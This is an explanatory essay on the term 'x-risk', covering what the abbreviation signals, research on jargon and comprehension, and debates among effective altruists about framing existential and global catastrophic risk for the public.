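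The first user's estimate also left out wars. Climate change could cause conflicts over resources, which could turn nuclear or involve biological weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such indirect dangers "existential risk factors". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that such a factor may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Someone could therefore think that warming would never kill everyone and still want to prevent it to reduce x-risk.

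Ord treats climate change as a factor, but his 2020 book *The Precipice* also lists runaway climate change and biodiversity loss as possible sources of existential risk, alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. He estimates a one in ten chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century, which is at least a hundred times the first LessWrong user's estimate for the climate.

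## What does saying "x-risk" signal, and when is it better avoided?

Someone who says "x-risk" without explaining it has probably spent time on LessWrong or the EA Forum, or with people who have. Listeners may also assume that the speaker understands Bostrom's concept of existential risk, belongs to a community that uses the term, and thinks the danger is serious. Any of these can be true without the others, and some are safer assumptions than others.

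### What a listener can infer

Someone who says "x-risk" is probably familiar with the idea of existential risk, but may not understand it well. People can pick up the abbreviation from a comment thread without reading a definition. A July 2020 post on the EA Forum gave examples of people in or near effective altruism who used "existential risk" to mean only extinction, and said others used it for any global catastrophe. Guthmann needed correcting on the same point in 2022 while writing a formal argument about the subject.

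Even a specialist audience may need a definition. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) includes a glossary for a talk at an EA Global conference, with an entry for "Existential Risk (X-Risk)". The entry mentions extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but not a permanent dictatorship.

Membership is harder to infer, because critics also need names for the things they criticise. In 2011 the transhumanist Michael Anissimov urged readers to join the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network, which the Lifeboat Foundation had advertised a year earlier, suggesting that people who wanted their lives to "actually mean something" could find a job through it. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, joked that people could achieve this "by becoming an existentialist", a pun on the school of philosophy much concerned with whether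 life has a meaning. In the same article, the journal then used "existential risk reduction" without quotation marks and asked why that shouldn't include criticism of transhumanism.

A reader agreed in the comments. The reader thought existential risk reduction was a worthy cause, but planned to support it by giving money to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity and the ETC Group, because they thought a world in which transhumanism succeeded would be almost as terrible as extinction. They knew the term and took the danger seriously, but wanted to defeat the people who had popularised it. But both the article and the comment use the full phrase. Outsiders have less reason to learn the abbreviation, so "x-risk" is somewhat better evidence of membership than the full phrase.

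The term also doesn't clearly show which community a speaker belongs to. One EA Forum user compiled a list of jargon that effective altruists should remember to explain, and left out "terms coined by EA (e.g. 'X-risk')" because the need to explain those was more obvious. But effective altruists did not coin "x-risk", since it was used in the 2007 headline about Bostrom's talk, before their movement was organised. The July 2020 post had warned against this kind of mistake. Its author had watched an experienced effective altruist tell a newcomer with a background in economics that a very common economic idea was a "concept from EA", which clearly put the newcomer off.

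The least safe assumption about someone who says "x-risk" is that they think the danger they're discussing is existential, since people also use the word to deny that. For example, one LessWrong user argued that climate change is not an x-risk. The rest of the sentence is usually a better guide to what the speaker believes. Someone who works on "x-risk reduction" almost certainly thinks such risks exist.

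### The case against jargon

The philosopher Amanda Askell defined jargon as a new term whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits in a particular setting. By this definition, "x-risk" could be jargon in a newspaper and a useful word on LessWrong. *Against jargon* (Askell, 2017) lists six drawbacks of new terms. They make a community harder to join, alienate people outside it and make it harder for its members to talk to other experts. They can also hide a vague idea behind a definite-sounding name, give whoever coined them too much ownership of an old idea, and make an idea seem more important than it is.

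Askell illustrated the problem of ownership with an invented word, "glopping", which means debating an issue while one person is emotional or defensive. Once people know the word, advice to avoid glopping sounds like a discovery, and it is hard to give the same advice without mentioning whoever coined the term.

The drawback that applies most clearly to "x-risk" is vagueness, since readers often disagree about what the x stands for. Askell's main argument for new terms is that they let people express a complicated idea briefly and then build on it. This is a good defence of "existential risk", which replaces a long definition, but a much weaker one of "x-risk", which saves only three more syllables. Askell also advised choosing a term close to an ordinary description, so that people who don't know its exact meaning get roughly the right impression. "Extinction risk" clearly fits this advice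 and "existential risk" partly does, but "x-risk" could mean almost anything to someone new to it.

The July 2020 post advised writers to check the source that introduced a term, to try saying the same thing without it, and to explain it or provide a link when they first used it. Writers who mean extinction should write "extinction risk".

Three months later Robert Wiblin, who works at 80,000 Hours, gave a talk on the subject at a student conference. In the discussion under Wiblin (2020), *When you shouldn't use EA jargon and how to avoid it*, several people explained why they used jargon. Thomas Kwa admitted to "signaling that I'm an insider", enjoying feeling clever, and making ideas too obscure for others to challenge. Wiblin's slides had called these "naughty reasons", but Kwa thought they met a real social need and that people would have to find another way to meet it. Another user,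 EdoArad, had justified jargon as a way of teaching people useful words, but had decided that the real causes were mostly anxiety and laziness.

A newcomer called MaximiseGood found the jargon "quite off-putting" and said it led to annoyance, feeling like an idiot and a lot of googling. MaximiseGood wanted a much larger movement and wondered how many people had already turned away. Wiblin preferred a smaller one, but did not think jargon was a good way to choose its members. He thought the most capable people were too busy to decode it and too secure to care about showing that they belonged.

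The main defence came from a user called casebash, who thought a standard term saves people from finding new words for an idea each time and hoping that everyone understands. Casebash added that when people adopt a community's language, "we draw them into our worldview". The first point is a good reason to have some agreed term. The second will appeal only to people who already like the worldview, and a journalist might reasonably treat it as a reason to use different words.

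As a compromise, one commenter suggested using the jargon and immediately translating it. Their example was "grok", a science-fiction word for understanding something deeply, but the method would work just as well for "x-risk". Newcomers learn what the abbreviation means and will recognise it next time.

### What experiments have found

Psychologists have tested several of these claims about jargon, though none of the experiments below used the term "x-risk".

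Kwa's admission fits a set of nine studies by Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky. *People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes one in which business students chose between two descriptions of a start-up to enter in a competition. Of those who thought they were up against graduates who had already founded companies, 41% chose the version full of jargon, compared with 29% of those who thought they were competing with undergraduates. Other participants in the research, who had been given a low status, reported worrying more about how the audience would judge them.

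The researchers also examined the titles of 64,000 theses and found more jargon and acronyms in those from lower-ranked universities, according to Columbia Business School. Most people who say "x-risk" are talking to others who know the word, and the most senior people in the field use it too, so these findings don't mean that people who say it are insecure. The research is more relevant to a newcomer who hopes the word will help them fit in. A commenter on the July 2020 post thought it could help, especially for people whom others don't immediately see as belonging. But Brown says that in other studies, audiences were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person used them.

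*Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* (Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports a small trial in which 60 heart-failure patients were randomly assigned to read text containing ten common medical terms, either abbreviated or in full. The patients understood 62% of the abbreviations and 95% of the full terms. Only 20% of those who saw "HF" knew that it meant heart failure.

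Spelling out an abbreviation did not always help much. Only 37% understood "MI", and only 53% understood "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack. Writers who expand "x-risk" to "existential risk" may likewise need to explain that "existential" covers more than extinction.

Jargon can also put people off even when an explanation is available. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, asked 650 American adults to read about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D printing of living tissue. Some read paragraphs that each contained ten technical terms or acronyms, and others read the same information in plainer words. On a seven-point scale for ease of reading, the jargon version averaged 4.57 and the plain version 5.27. Half the readers could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this didn't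 change the scores.

Readers who found the text harder were also more inclined to argue with it, and those who argued with it saw the technologies as more dangerous. Harder text probably wouldn't help a campaigner who wants people to worry about AI, because those readers would be arguing with a warning.

In a further analysis of the same 650 people, those who had read jargon said they were less interested in science and less qualified to discuss it. Hillary Shulman, who led that analysis, said in Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) that difficult words signal to people "that they don't belong". She concluded that defining the terms doesn't undo this effect. That may be too pessimistic for "x-risk", which an article needs to explain only once, in the sentence itself, whereas these readers met ten terms in a paragraph and had to look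 for the definitions.

Urgency also seems to affect how much harm jargon does. In the first weeks of American lockdowns, Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, showed 393 people information about COVID-19, floods or federal emergency policy, with or without 20 technical terms. Jargon made the texts about floods and policy harder to read and less persuasive, but had no detectable effect on the one about COVID-19. The researchers explain this by suggesting that frightened people are willing to make an effort. If so, jargon about existential risk would do more harm among people campaigners still need to persuade than among those who are already worried.

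Jargon can make a bad explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In the first, some participants read circular explanations, such as that candy gives off light when crushed because it is being crushed. Mentioning "charged leptons" raised the average satisfaction rating from about 2.8 to 3.5. Complete explanations in plain language scored about 4.4 in a separate experiment. People assumed that the unfamiliar words filled the gap in the explanation, and even invented words had this effect. The effect shrank when participants had to write their own explanation. "Advanced AI is dangerous because it poses an x-risk" is circular in the same way, and may sound more informative than it is.

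*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, a survey of 1,192 people, found no evidence that plain language makes readers think less of the writer's expertise or become too sure of their own. Readers of the plainer text thought its author was more honest and better-intentioned.

### Is "x-risk" the blunter choice?

Some people in the field have recommended talking about x-risk because they think the alternatives are too abstract or too polite. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that introductions to effective altruism spent too long on moral philosophy. In the full title of *Post 45* (2022), he urged readers to simplify their pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk". He argued that two claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that engineered or natural diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. Anyone who accepted either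 claim would have reason to work on the problem, whatever they thought about people living thousands of years from now. Nanda did not really identify as a longtermist.

The pitch is blunt even without the abbreviation. When Nanda set out the two claims, he wrote "human extinction", which a stranger would understand. He used "x-risk" in the title and headings, which suited his readers, effective altruists who needed advice on what to tell strangers.

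Critch agreed with Nanda in a comment and said this was why *ARCHES* had "existential safety" in its title instead of "AI safety" or other "euphemistic / dog-whistley terms". A dog whistle is a phrase with a second meaning that only insiders notice. "Existential safety" is more direct, but outsiders may not notice that the abbreviations "x-safety" and "x-risk" concern the end of humanity.

Two months after Nanda, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument about the word "longtermism", which effective altruists were increasingly using to promote their work. One of his examples was *What We Owe the Future*, a forthcoming book arguing for longtermism. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander (2022) pointed out that if dangerous AI might arrive within decades, it could kill "you and everyone you know", and people could find that alarming without caring about the year 30,000.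 He thought longtermist philosophers should say they were longtermists, but preferred to talk to everyone else about existential risk. He used the full phrase in his title and recommendation, and "x-risks" appears only in passing.

Another commenter objected that "existential risk" also invokes the distant future, since it is defined as a risk to humanity's long-term potential. The commenter thought "imminent risk of human extinction" would better tell people that they might soon die. The objection seems right by definition, but most listeners don't know the definition and would understand roughly what Alexander intended.

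The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the book, replied that people should promote both ideas and see which caught on. He worried about recruits who cared only about x-risk. If progress in AI slowed and the danger seemed to recede, they might lose interest in the long-term future altogether. Others might decide that the benefits of AI outweighed a small risk and try to speed it up. He compared this with persuading people to eat less meat for their health, after which some of them switch from beef to chicken. (That is worse for animals, because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat.)

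Claire Zabel, who led a team at the funder Open Philanthropy that tried to bring more people into longtermist work, agreed with Alexander in a memo she wrote in July 2022 and published in June 2023. She thought recruiters were losing good people who found effective altruism too philosophical or too much about being a do-gooder. She also found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to a general movement while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. The best counterargument she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had come in through existential risk alone, though by 2023 this had become less true. Like Nanda, she wrote "x-risk" freely to colleagues, but she proposed telling outsiders that "you and your loved ones might literally die".

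### Global catastrophes and other rival labels

By the end of 2023, some organisations had switched to the term "global catastrophic risk" (GCR), which covers disasters that do serious harm worldwide even if humanity would recover. Barnes (2023) collected examples in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*. Open Philanthropy had renamed Zabel's team "GCR Capacity Building", and the charity Giving What We Can had a new fund with the goal of "Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks". These changes mostly replaced "longtermism", not "x-risk", so they are only indirect evidence that anyone thought the abbreviation was a problem.

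Barnes suspected that public relations explained nearly all of the change, and thought it would be somewhat deceptive if organisations had changed their words but not their reasons. Zabel answered that public relations was mostly not her motive. She had come to expect powerful AI sooner, and thought "GCR" better described what recruiters wanted to discuss. A Giving What We Can researcher said the charity wanted a category broad enough for donors with different motives. An AI safety researcher added that she was not a longtermist, and that plenty of potential colleagues weren't either.

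Barnes also thought the new label hid an important distinction. For many longtermists, a disaster that kills 99% of people is far less bad than one that kills everyone, provided that the survivors recover. But the distinction matters much less to someone afraid of dying, who would almost certainly die in either disaster. Arepo, the forum user who had criticised longtermist terminology a year earlier, used this point against Nanda and Alexander. Arepo wrote that a speaker who only takes seriously disasters that leave no survivors is being "very misleading" when warning people that they and everyone they know might die. An appeal to personal survival fits "global catastrophic risk" better than "x-risk", and Nanda partly conceded this when he wrote that the collapse of civilisation seemed bad enough to him.

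The public may prefer the newer label too. In the reply to Alexander, MacAskill mentioned tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which "global catastrophic risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk". David Moss of Rethink Priorities later cautioned that the group had not designed that work to compare these approaches.

None of the three pilot studies that Rethink Priorities published in November 2024 included "x-risk", but one asked roughly 2,100 American adults how much they liked related terms, descriptions of them, or both together. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular, and both it and "existential risk reduction" did better than "longtermism", the least popular term. Most of the terms, including these three, scored well below their descriptions, apparently because people who saw only a name did not know what it meant and gave a neutral answer.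 An abbreviation of one of these names would probably leave even more people unsure.

"Catastrophic" has critics too. One forum user said that "catastrophe avoidance" sounded more plausible than "x-risk" and avoided the confusion with extinction. Another replied that a bank losing $500 million is also a catastrophe, and accused the AI company Anthropic of using the word to avoid talking about extinction. This user saw no reason to give up "x-risk", which was already a short name for the work they considered most important. A third thought writers should at least add "global". In a separate discussion, a commenter found even "existential risk" more confusing than helpful for a general audience, and recommended naming the outcome, such as human extinction or an AI takeover.

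"AI notkilleveryoneism" takes that advice to an extreme. The name is half a joke, but it makes clear what its supporters fear. It also sounds like an ideology, which may make people less willing to say they support it. Two forum users debating how to win over the public noticed that its supporters seemed to be "both a tiny minority and a majority at the same time". Few people would use the name, but in a survey that one of them quoted, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the danger should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. The other user thought the real task was to show people who share this concern that they are in the majority.

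A more recent paper on communicating AI risk also argues for engaging the public, because democratic governments don't make policy in isolation. Alongside existential risk, it considers job losses, relationships and mental health, which people can discuss without learning new vocabulary. The survey question, which asked about "the risk of extinction from AI", didn't require any either.
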